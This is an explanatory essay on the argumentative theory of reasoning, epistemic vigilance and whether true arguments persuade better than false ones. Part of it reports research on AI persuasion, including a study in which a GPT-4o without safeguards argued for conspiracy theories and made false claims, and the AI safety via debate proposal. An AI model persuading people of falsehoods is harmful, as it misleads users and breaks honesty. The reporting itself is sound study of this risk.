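# The argumentative theory of reasoning, epistemic vigilance and whether good arguments win

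## What would it mean for truth to have an advantage in argument?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out the argumentative theory of reasoning in 2011. They hold that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. If people judge arguments well, it seems to follow that correct conclusions should spread wherever people argue, and that a group that discusses a question should usually end up knowing more than it did before. Psychologists have tested this mostly with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

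The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more. The correct answer is 5 cents. The bat then costs $1.05, which is $1.00 more than the ball, and the two together cost $1.10.

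Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, included the bat-and-ball problem in a three-question test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. Only 17 percent got all three questions right, and 33 percent got none. Even at MIT, where scores were highest, fewer than half got all three. People who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 92 percent of respondents would solve it, while those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. In the margins Frederick often found a 10 crossed out beside a 5, and never the reverse. Yet the solution, as he noted, is easy to understand once someone explains it, which makes the problem well suited to testing whether an argument can lead people to an answer they didn't find alone.

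### The cards and the married couple

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

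People tend to pick the A and the 4, but the correct answer is the A and the 7. The A needs checking because an odd number on its back would break the rule, and the 7 needs checking because a vowel on its back would break it too. Nothing on the back of the 4 or the K could break the rule, since it allows an even number to go with any letter and a consonant to go with any number. Sperber and Mercier, in *Reasoning as a social competence*, put the share of people who solve this on their own at about 10 percent, although it takes only elementary deduction.

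The "Paul and Linda" problem involves three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, while she is looking at John, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they don't know whether Linda is married.

The correct answer is yes, and the proof has two cases. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. A married person is looking at an unmarried one in both cases, so the answer is yes even though nobody knows whether Linda is married.

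Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) put a version of this to 215 people online in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Only 19 answered yes and could say why. Another nine answered yes for a bad reason, for example that Linda is looking at an unmarried man, which is true but proves nothing until one knows whether Linda is married. The researchers did not count those nine as having solved the problem. They were right not to, because someone who reaches the right answer by luck has no argument to give anyone else.

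### Problems with a proof and problems without one

Social psychologists call all three of these intellective tasks, which are problems whose correct answer someone can demonstrate within a system of logic, mathematics or language that the participants share. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) chose the bat and ball and Paul and Linda problems partly because participants can understand the correct answer from the information in the problem and the arithmetic or logic they already have, without needing to trust anyone.

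The opposite is a judgmental task, a question of evaluation or taste with no generally accepted way to demonstrate an answer. The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin drew this distinction, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, describe as the most influential way of sorting the thinking tasks that groups do. They treat it as a continuum, with attitudes and mock jury decisions near the judgmental end and algebra problems near the other.

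The word "judgmental" covers two different situations. If friends disagree about which of two paintings is more beautiful, there may be no fact that would make one of them right. Jurors disagree about a fact, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but none of them can prove it to the others the way someone who has solved the bat and ball problem can prove that the ball costs 5 cents. So it makes sense to ask whether argument moves jurors toward the truth, but finding out is very hard because an experimenter needs to know the right answer before scoring anyone's change of mind.

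### Two rates

Suppose a researcher does know the right answer. People first solve the problem alone. Each then reads or hears an argument against the answer they gave, and has a chance to change it. Two proportions describe what happens:

- *a* is the share of people with a wrong answer who switch to the right one after hearing an argument for it.
- *b* is the share of people with the right answer who switch away from it after hearing an argument against it.

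Truth has an advantage when an argument for the correct answer persuades people who are wrong more often than an argument for a wrong answer persuades people who are right, that is, when *a* is greater than *b*.

Trouche and colleagues used almost exactly this procedure with the bat-and-ball problem. They took their arguments from earlier participants who had explained their answers aloud. One participant argued for 5 cents by pointing out that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat give both the right difference and the right total. Another argued for 10 cents by reasoning that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. The researchers matched the arguments for length and for the number of clauses and connecting words, and *a* was far higher than *b*.

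Matching the arguments and using ordinary people's explanations both matter, because an expert who knows the ball costs 5 cents will probably write a better case for 5 cents than for 10, and a high value of *a* might then reflect the expert's effort. The two rates are always specific to a problem, a group of people and a set of arguments. There is therefore no single value of *a* for truth in general, and a truth advantage on one kind of question is only weak evidence for one on another.

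Counting how many people changed their minds in each direction, without considering the rates, can be very misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 people start out right and 80 start out wrong, and arguments for both answers are equally persuasive, with *a* and *b* both at 30 percent. Then 24 people move to the right answer and 6 move away from it. Truth has no advantage in this group, yet the number who are right nearly doubles, from 20 to 38. This happens only because many more people started out wrong and could switch.

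In 1999, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments for both answers to a series of reasoning problems. On most of the problems, more people shifted to the standard correct answer than away from it. That is encouraging, but to tell whether truth had an advantage, we also need to know how many people started with each answer.

To say that truth has an advantage is to claim more than that arguments change minds. Arguments change minds if either *a* or *b* is above zero, even if *b* is larger. A skilled salesman, for example, can change minds whether or not his claims are true.

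It is also weaker than the claim that truth wins in the end. Suppose that in another group of 100 people, 90 are right, *a* is 30 percent and *b* is 20 percent. Truth has a clear advantage, but only 3 of the 10 wrong people switch to the right answer, while 18 of the 90 right people abandon it, so the number who are right drops from 90 to 75. If the same rates held round after round, the group would settle at around 60 right answers. For everyone to end up right, *b* has to be zero or very close to it, so that people who have found the correct answer keep it while the others gradually adopt it.

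Researchers who study groups use the term "truth wins" for something like this, meaning that a group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it. This standard is demanding because, in a group of four, one person who understands the cards must hold out against three people with a plausible wrong answer and then persuade all three.

### Why reflection needs the advantage

A reflection procedure, as the term is used here, is any arrangement that has people think, read arguments or discuss before their judgment is recorded. For example, jurors deliberate before they vote, a committee asks for the case on both sides, and a careful voter reads the opposing leaflet. The aim is a better judgment than people would have given straight away.

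That hope depends on the truth advantage. Suppose half the people in a room are right about something and half are wrong, and good and bad arguments persuade equally well. After an hour of discussion, many will have changed their minds and may feel that they have learned something. But a person who switched is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the switch is no sign that their judgment improved. If *b* is greater than *a*, it is a sign that their judgment got worse.

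This can happen when people hear actual arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. An automated fact check classified 91 percent of the theories across their studies as false. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger than those against them, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

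These are average movements on a scale, so they don't translate directly into *a* and *b*. One difference did favour truth. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Still, this is plainly different from the bat and ball, where anyone can check that $1.05 and 5 cents make $1.10. The chatbot was free to make up its evidence, and about a quarter of the checkable claims it made in favour of the theories were plainly false, but participants couldn't have identified the false ones from the conversation alone.

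Some people have proposed relying heavily on reflection procedures. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side would usually win. They warned that even an unbiased judge might not be sophisticated enough, since a good argument may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and a debater may be unable to convince the judge that a sound method of reasoning is sound. They recommended testing this by having humans debate each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reported an encouraging result, at least for human judges.

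### From an evolved function to better judgment

The argumentative theory offers a reason to expect that reflection will usually work. The reasoning runs in four steps, each of which is supposed to support the next:

1. Human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments.
2. People are therefore good at evaluating other people's arguments, even though the arguments they produce for themselves are biased.
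3. Groups therefore solve logic problems that most of their members fail alone.
4. People who reflect before judging should therefore do better on questions at large, including ones that look nothing like a logic problem.

Mercier and Sperber explicitly argue that people's skill at evaluating reasons helps groups succeed. They told Prosocial World (2018) that people in groups still produce biased and lazy reasons, but that groups succeed because members are much more objective and demanding about the reasons they hear from each other. Mercier had already made the general claim in a 2016 review that the more debate and conflict of opinion there is, the more the evaluation of reasons dominates their production, and the better the result.

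Group results alone cannot establish this, however. A group might settle on 5 cents because the member who worked it out is also the most sure of herself, and the others defer to her without following her argument. If so, groups would do well on these problems even if no one in them was much good at evaluating arguments, and they would do badly whenever the confident member was wrong. People could also be good at evaluating arguments for reasons unrelated to the function Mercier and Sperber propose, so evidence for the skill is only indirect evidence for their account of its origin.

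Generalizing from the three puzzles to questions at large is the largest step and the one with the least support. In all three puzzles, participants have every premise in front of them, and the usual wrong answer fails a check that takes a few seconds once someone has pointed it out. Few of the questions people deliberate about are like that. Mercier (2025) also attaches conditions in *Reasoning and Argumentation*: discussion seems to improve a group's performance when its members share an incentive to get the answer right and disagree about what it is. Opposing parties in a legislature often lack the shared incentive, and a group of like-minded friends may lack the disagreement. Even if the argumentative theory is correct about how reasoning evolved and about the card and ball puzzles, people in either of those settings might finish an argument no closer to the truth.

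## How do people guard against being misled?

Mercier and Sperber trace whatever skill people have at judging other people's arguments to an older problem, which is that anyone who learns from others can be deceived by them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for checking the source and content of what they are told before accepting it. They called this epistemic vigilance and treated judging arguments as only one part of it.

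### Why listening is a gamble

A listener wants true and relevant information. A speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, for example to get him to buy her car, and if he believes her she gets that effect whether or not she told the truth. Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, set out the payoffs of a single exchange:

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
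|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is truthful** | Speaker gains, listener gains | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| **Speaker is untruthful** | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's only loss is wasted effort. Her payoffs are the same in both rows, so the exchange itself doesn't reward her for honesty. Telling the truth often serves her best anyway. If she wants help moving a sofa, for example, she needs to give the right address. But listeners still have to be selective, because believing everything would soon attract liars and believing nothing would keep them from learning from others.

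Communication can last over evolutionary time only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If listeners generally lost by listening, natural selection would favour people who ignored what others said, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people talk all the time, Sperber infers that listeners must be able to adjust their trust well enough to gain more than they lose.

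Repeated dealings give speakers a reason to be honest, because a liar can lose her audience, but Sperber thinks this only partly removes the need for vigilance. A speaker gains from lying only in some situations, so a man who lies about how much he drinks may be reliable about train times. He may also be the only person who knows what you need to find out. Listeners therefore do better to adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation than to stop listening to everyone who has ever lied to them, although this lets people get away with occasional lies.

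### Competence and benevolence

A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She is just as competent then, but she has a motive to mislead you.

Keeping track of all this takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged photographs of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. Trustworthiness ratings in the two conditions correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness ratings. People evidently look for trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment did not test whether they can see it in a face.

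People can be vigilant and still trust each other. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people pass within inches of strangers and trust them not to collide. They also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. They can trust each other largely because everyone is watching. Similarly, a vigilant listener might accept nearly everything she hears. This makes the theory harder to test, because evidence that people usually believe each other does not count against it.

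### Checking what the speaker says

Listeners can also check the message itself. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you can't reasonably believe both that he is a doctor and that he is 22.

Listeners can check whether a remark contradicts what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues call this coherence checking, and they argue that it takes very little effort, because a listener already has to bring some related beliefs to mind to understand the remark and may notice a contradiction as he does. The check is imperfect because he compares the remark only with those few beliefs, not with everything he knows.

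How a listener responds to a contradiction depends on how much he trusts the speaker and how firmly he holds his own belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, you don't believe him. If you had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your guess. The choice is harder when Lucy, whom you trust, says something that conflicts with your fairly firm belief that Gil is a doctor. You then have to lower your confidence in either Lucy or that belief. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence, usually after some conscious thought about which belief to give up. The speaker can try to influence that choice with an argument, for instance by reminding the listener of something he knows but had not considered.

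A listener who is unsure about a claim can still remember who made it. In *The mind's meta-data*, Mermelstein (2021) ran seven experiments in which 1,681 participants read stories containing both ordinary ideas and ideas that violate basic expectations about the world. In the first experiment, people remembered which speaker had told them the strange ideas better than they did for the ordinary ones. They also better remembered the places and dates associated with strange ideas, although the link to the speaker lasted longer. It is less clear whether this memory advantage serves specifically to keep track of informants. One experiment found it only for messages that other people had told, as one would expect if its purpose were vigilance. In the follow-up, however, people also better remembered to whom a strange idea had been told.

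### What young children do

Young children do not believe everything they are told, according to the studies that Sperber and colleagues review. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they believe to be false. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, several people working for the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer, but most three-year-olds relied on what they saw themselves.

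Vigilance towards liars seems to develop later. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) told children that one puppet was kind and another was mean, and three-year-olds preferred to believe the kind one. But when told that a puppet was a "big liar" who always lied, three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway. Children aged four and older worked out that the opposite of what the puppet said must be true. Around the same age, children become better at deceiving others and begin to pass the standard tests of whether they understand that other people can hold false beliefs.

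In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that these experiments made the children's task too easy. The experimenters either told the children in advance whom to distrust, let them watch an informant make mistakes, or had the informant contradict what the children could see for themselves. The studies show that children use evidence about a speaker once they have it, but not that they can tell an honest stranger from a dishonest one, which they would have to do in most conversations with people they don't know.

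### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Some psychologists and philosophers think that people believe whatever they understand, if only for a moment, and that doubting takes an extra step. The idea comes from Spinoza. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people first understand a statement and only then accept or reject it.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues explained the difference by imagining two libraries. One puts a red label on fiction and a blue label on nonfiction, so a book with no label is obviously unsorted. The other saves effort by labelling only fiction, so a new novel looks just like nonfiction until the librarian labels it. If the mind works like the second library, interrupting people before they can label a false statement should leave them thinking it is true.

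To test this, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, showed 35 students 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The students thought they were learning Hopi words, but the researchers had made the words up. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone then sounded, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they had to say which statements were true.

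Interruption hardly affected how well students recognized true statements. They identified 55 percent correctly without an interruption and 58 percent with one. For false statements, the figure fell from 55 to 35 percent with an interruption, and the share mistaken for true rose from 21 to 33 percent. When students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, so they were not just answering "true" whenever they were unsure. However, each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the percentages for those statements rest on about 70 answers.

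Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care about these statements. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, so you might not bother to remember it, whereas you learn a good deal about Patrick if you find out that "Patrick is a good father" is false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with more informative statements like this one, and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

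A later replication, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), used statements about the real world of varying plausibility. With plausible statements, participants mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert had found. With implausible statements, the pattern reversed. This is even harder to reconcile with Spinoza, because if people stored everything as true until they had time to reject it, they should have made Gilbert's mistake with implausible statements too. It looks more as if people who had lost track of the right answer fell back on what seemed likely.

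The Spinozan view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people form beliefs without first consulting what they already believe, much as someone who stubs his toe on a rock gets angry at it despite knowing that rocks don't deserve anger. In Pantazi, Kissine and Klein's *The Power of the Truth Bias*, false information affected people's memory and judgment even when nothing distracted them.

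The most interesting recent evidence on this side comes from Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*. Psychologists have long known that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even if they only saw it in a true-or-false quiz. This might happen just because the statement feels familiar, so Mikell and Powell asked about other statements that the first one implied or ruled out. For example, some people read that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which is false. They later rated the truth of a second statement, that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. This is true, but it could hardly have happened if the first statement were true. The two statements share few ideas, so familiarity with one should not make the other feel less true.

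Across three experiments with 1,020 people, reading the first kind of statement shifted ratings of the second kind. This suggests that people can absorb a claim, and even draw conclusions from it, without being given a reason to believe it.

That is a problem for anyone who thinks vigilance keeps out every unsupported claim, but Sperber and colleagues never said it does. They hold that listeners adopt a tentative "stance of trust" to understand a speaker, and they accept that this may bias people towards believing her. A shift in average ratings fits that view about as well as it fits Spinoza's. *Is Earth a perfect square?* challenges coherence checking more directly, because it reports that repetition makes even highly implausible statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, seem more true. But someone's rating can rise several points on a 100-point scale while they remain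 quite sure that cheetahs are faster.

### Vigilant listeners or honest speakers?

People are bad at spotting liars. In a typical experiment, participants watch videos of strangers and say who is lying. Michaelian puts the average accuracy at about 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. People do badly partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 percent of respondents said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no relationship between lying and looking away, five found that liars looked away more, and six found that they looked away less.

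The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the results with his truth-default theory, whose core claim is that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. He adds that a few liars are so transparent that almost everyone catches them, while the rest are almost impossible to detect.

An example shows how this can produce 54 percent accuracy. Suppose a listener hears 50 honest statements and 50 lies, five of them obvious. She catches the obvious lies and believes 80 percent of everything else. She is then right about 40 of the honest statements, the five obvious lies and nine of the other 45 lies, which makes 54 correct judgments out of 100. Her habit of trusting people works well when most of them are telling the truth. If 90 of the 100 statements were honest and one lie in ten were still obvious, she would be right about 75 times.

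Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that vigilance contributes only a little. Lying has drawbacks for the speaker even if the listener notices nothing. The liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and suppress the truth while watching how the listener reacts. Most people also feel bad about lying, and they risk their reputations if the truth comes out later. Michaelian thinks listeners trust by default and check deliberately only when a speaker behaves oddly.

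How much vigilance matters therefore depends on how common false messages are. Suppose a listener gains 1 point from believing a true message and loses 2 from believing a false one. If 60 of every 100 messages are true, a listener who believes everything loses 20 points overall and would be better off not listening. Communication could then survive only if listeners were vigilant. If 90 are true, he gains 70 points without checking anything, and vigilance could add at most another 20. Michaelian thinks the real world is closer to the second case. The surveys he cites suggest that most people lie infrequently, although he admits that this evidence is limited. He also infers that lying must be rare from the fact that communication survives even though people are bad at detecting lies. This inference has the same form as Sperber's inference that listeners must be vigilant, and is just as indirect.

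Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), whose title states his answer. If speakers tell the truth partly because they expect listeners to check, honesty cannot be an alternative explanation to vigilance. How far he and Michaelian disagree depends on what counts as vigilance. Michaelian agrees that people often discover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or from other people, and that liars suffer for it. He doesn't call this vigilance, because he reserves the word for detecting a lie as it is told. Sperber's position looks much stronger if later discovery counts too.

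The 54 percent figure comes from people judging strangers' behavior on video, so it is little evidence of how well people judge whether a claim makes sense. Michaelian also limits his argument to vigilance about honesty. Someone who is bad at reading faces could still notice that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together.

### The case against gullibility

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extended the argument to mass persuasion, claiming that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than most people suppose and succeed mainly when the message is one people already wanted to hear. He also thinks many popular false beliefs have little effect on what people do. His account of persuasion fits *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, which argues that people are more likely to reject a message the more it conflicts with what they already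 believe. If that is right, people's usual mistake is to accept too little of what others tell them.

*Belief*, a recent defence of the opposing Spinozan view, argues that people often believe claims without considering whether they are plausible or come from a reliable source. Against this, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews evidence that people also reject information spontaneously.

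Mercier's case has a further difficulty. A failed campaign shows that people are hard to persuade, but it doesn't show that they can tell what is true. A stubborn person will resist good evidence as well as propaganda.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, distinguish three reasons someone may believe a false claim. He may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, he may accept most claims, or the claim may suit his side. The researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to judge true and false political statements, and supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines to judge true and false statements about the vaccines. In both studies, people who did better on tests of cognitive reflection, such as the one containing the bat-and-ball problem, were better at telling true from false. But people's general readiness to accept claims and their bias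 towards their own side also explained a considerable part of who believed the false statements. Someone who is rarely fooled by the other party's falsehoods can therefore still be easily fooled by his own party's.

### What vigilance does not guarantee

Consider again the listener who hears 60 true messages and 40 false ones. Suppose he becomes vigilant and rejects 20 of the false messages, but also six of the true ones. He now believes 54 true messages and 20 false ones. With the same payoffs as before, he is 14 points ahead instead of 20 points down, so listening has become worthwhile. Yet more than a quarter of what he believes from these messages is false. Evolution could favour vigilance of this quality without ever making it much better. Sperber argued similarly in 2001 that a significant share of the beliefs people get from others is likely to be false even when communication is working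 as it should.

The mistakes also follow a pattern. Suppose a man believes that antibiotics cure colds. A pharmacist tells him that they don't, and a neighbour tells him that they do. If he trusts the two equally, coherence checking will lead him to doubt the pharmacist, because the pharmacist's true statement conflicts with what he believes and the neighbour's false one fits it. The more firmly he holds the false belief, the more reliably he will reject the truth. Similarly, if someone is sure that the ball costs 10 cents and a woman tells him that it costs 5, he has no reason to believe her over himself unless she can show him why.

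## Why would reasoning evolve to argue?

A woman who knows that the ball costs 5 cents can try to convince a man who is sure it costs 10 by giving him a reason to trust her, such as that she teaches mathematics, or by giving him an argument. Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article *Why do humans reason?*, which set out the argumentative theory, proposes that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because arguments let people communicate even when they don't trust each other enough to take each other's word.

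### Convincing someone who doesn't trust you

Suppose she chooses the argument and asks him to add up the prices of a 10-cent ball and a bat that costs $1.00 more. He gets $1.20, but the total he was given is $1.10, and he has checked every step himself. The same coherence checking that first made him reject her answer now gives him a reason to reject his own answer of 10 cents.

The speaker usually starts from premises that the listener already believes or is willing to take on trust. She then shows him that, given those premises, accepting her conclusion is more coherent than rejecting it. He doesn't have to think that she is honest or clever. Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out in *Replies to Critics* that a mathematical proof is just as convincing to a competent reader if a scoundrel wrote it.

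Most everyday arguments still require some trust. In his 2016 review, *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier imagines that Sarah is about to take subway line A. If her partner Martin only tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has only his word for it, but she may trust him to notice a closed line even if she doesn't trust his sense of direction. If she suspected him of lying, the argument wouldn't persuade her.

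Argument can benefit both the speaker and the listener. The speaker gets across a message that the listener would otherwise have rejected, and the listener learns something true that he would have been too cautious to accept without an argument.

### Inferences and arguments

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" more narrowly than most people do, to mean only finding and judging reasons. They distinguish it from inference, which is any process that produces new beliefs, expectations or plans from what a person already has in mind. If you notice that the milk smells bad and don't drink it, you have made an inference, but you needn't have thought about reasons. If someone tells you not to drink the milk because it smells bad, she has given you an argument, because she presents a premise about the smell as a reason for a conclusion about what to do.

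Mercier and Sperber argue that we recognize good reasons by intuition. It seems obvious, for instance, that a bad smell is a good reason not to drink milk. Their own example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people find it convincing at once, yet philosophers still disagree about why it is a good argument, or whether it is. A longer argument is a series of such steps, each of which has to seem right. You can ask for a further argument that a step is sound, but then you have to judge that argument too, and eventually you have to find one convincing without further argument.

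Mercier and Sperber treat reasoning as one intuitive mechanism among many, whereas many psychologists divide the mind into a fast, intuitive "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2" that can correct it. For Mercier and Sperber, reasoning specializes in the relation between premises and conclusions. People can give reasons for anything from a choice of dinner to a theorem, so this narrow skill can be useful on every topic.

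In *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, Santibáñez Yáñez (2012) objects that the line between inference and argument remains unclear. Mercier and Sperber say that an argument at least partly spells out the reasons for its conclusion. But spelling something out is a social act, and Santibáñez Yáñez asks how it relates to the logical connection between premise and conclusion. Mercier (2012) helps clarify this in his reply, *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, where he defines reasoning as representing one thing as a good or bad reason for another, whether or not the person says so aloud.

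The narrow definition also limits the theory's scope. Mascarenhas (2019) objected that Mercier and Sperber had condemned a whole field, although many of its theories were meant to explain intuitive inferences such as the one that leads people to answer 10 cents. Mercier and Sperber replied that they do not dispute that those inferences serve the individual. Their claim about arguing covers only how people handle reasons.

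If people judge arguments by intuition, they may be able to do it well without any training in logic, but intuition can also mislead them. In the bat-and-ball problem, the usual argument for 10 cents seems sound to many people until someone does the subtraction. So this part of the theory explains how people could judge arguments, but not how accurately they do it.

### What "function" means here

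A trait's biological function is an effect that helps explain why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. People use their feet for both walking and running, but a foot whose whole sole rests on the ground is better suited to walking, which is good evidence that walking is its main function. Mercier and Sperber apply the same reasoning to reasoning itself. They accept that it has other uses, but think its design suits arguing best.

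The older view, which Mercier and Sperber trace to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Keith Stanovich have held versions of it, usually adding that reasoning does this by correcting mistaken intuitions. Mercier and Sperber object that people who reason alone about an intuitive answer tend to justify it instead of correcting it. But the people who crossed out 10 and wrote 5 on Frederick's test seem to have corrected themselves without help. Mercier and Sperber agree that this happens, but they doubt that it happens often enough to explain why humans have such a demanding ability, or why it works the way it does.

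Mercier and Sperber admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, although anthropologists have often seen people argue in small-scale societies today. Nearly all the evidence about why reasoning evolved therefore has to come from experiments on living people, and from whether their reasoning has the strengths and weaknesses you would expect in a tool for arguing.

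Mercier dwells on people's failures because the older view does not easily explain why people reason so poorly on their own. Groups often solve problems that individuals get wrong, but he concedes that their success does little to favour his theory, because the older view never implied that groups would reason badly.

In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber added a second function of reasoning, which is to justify oneself to others. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) explain that people depend on cooperation with others outside their family, and nobody wants an unreliable partner. To protect their reputations, people therefore justify their actions, and others judge whether those justifications are acceptable. Mercier and Sperber now call the combined account "interactionist".

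### Sarah and Martin choose a flat

Sarah and Martin also have to choose between two flats to rent. She prefers one in Soho and he prefers one in Brooklyn. Mercier uses their conversation to explain what the theory predicts.

Martin says that the Brooklyn flat has a lower rent and would give him a shorter commute. He doesn't mention the advantages of Soho, because he won't persuade Sarah by giving her reasons to keep her opinion. The first prediction is therefore that people will show a strong myside bias when they produce arguments.

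Sarah answers that her own commute would be longer. Martin then points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He would have made a better case if he had dealt with her objection from the start. But she might instead have said that she has had the worse commute for years, or that the new one would take her through rough parts of the city at rush hour. Preparing for every possible objection would take a lot of work, most of it wasted. It is easier to give the first reasonable argument he thinks of and then answer whatever objection she raises. So we would also expect people to be lazy when they produce arguments.

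Sarah has to be more careful as a listener. If she accepted every argument, Martin could talk her into a flat that is bad for her, but if she rejected them all, she might turn down the better flat. The theory therefore predicts that people will be demanding when they evaluate someone else's arguments, but objective enough to accept a good one they would rather not hear.

If Martin thought the matter over alone, nobody would make up for his bias and laziness. He would find reasons for Brooklyn, fail to examine them and perhaps become more sure of himself. Someone with no firm preference risks choosing whatever he can most easily justify. Mercier gives the example of shoppers choosing between electronic products at the same price. They find it hard to justify buying the one with fewer features, so they often buy one full of features they don't need, then find it more complicated to use and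 less satisfying.

### When reasoning should help

Mercier sorts these cases into a table by how much dialogue there is and by how much the arguments conflict with what people think.

| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking alone** | You already have a strong opinion. You find reasons for it and accept even weak ones. | You are torn between options. You choose the one for which you can find the most reasons. |
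| **Receiving an argument without discussing it** | You have a strong opinion and the argument is inconclusive. You think of objections to it, and you stay where you were or become more certain. | The argument is strong, or it is decent and your opinion is weak. You move towards its conclusion. |
| **Discussion** | Everyone agrees. Reasons for the shared view pile up with little scrutiny, and people may become more extreme. | People disagree. They judge each other's arguments, and the best-defended opinion has the most influence. |

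Evaluation dominates in only two of the six cells, the lower two on the right. Those are where Mercier expects good outcomes.

Whether a group agrees depends on the question it is discussing. Mercier and Sperber mention twelve Quakers who campaigned in Britain against slavery. The group settled on ending the British slave trade, although its members all wanted to abolish slavery and might have talked each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which had no chance at the time. Mercier and Sperber suggest this may be because they disagreed about the means, and so still had something to argue about.

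The middle row is harder to test than it looks. If someone reads an argument against his opinion and doesn't change his mind, Mercier can say that the reader judged it fairly but found it too weak to outweigh his existing beliefs. If the reader becomes more certain, Mercier can say that he thought of objections and nobody was there to answer them. If the reader does change his mind, Mercier can say that the argument was strong enough. All of these outcomes fit the table unless a researcher knows beforehand how strong the argument is. Judging the argument's strength beforehand is possible for the bat and ball problem, where anyone can verify the proof, but much harder for an argument about immigration.

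The last cell also contains an assumption, Mercier's claim that the best-defended opinion is usually the best one available. This doesn't follow from people being demanding listeners, since a false claim may be easier to defend than a true one.

### What does the speaker gain?

The myside bias is central to Mercier and Sperber's evidence, but Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, doubts that they have explained it. He can see why a speaker would benefit from making you believe whatever suits her, but not why she would benefit from making you believe whatever she already believes, true or false, which is what the bias helps her do.

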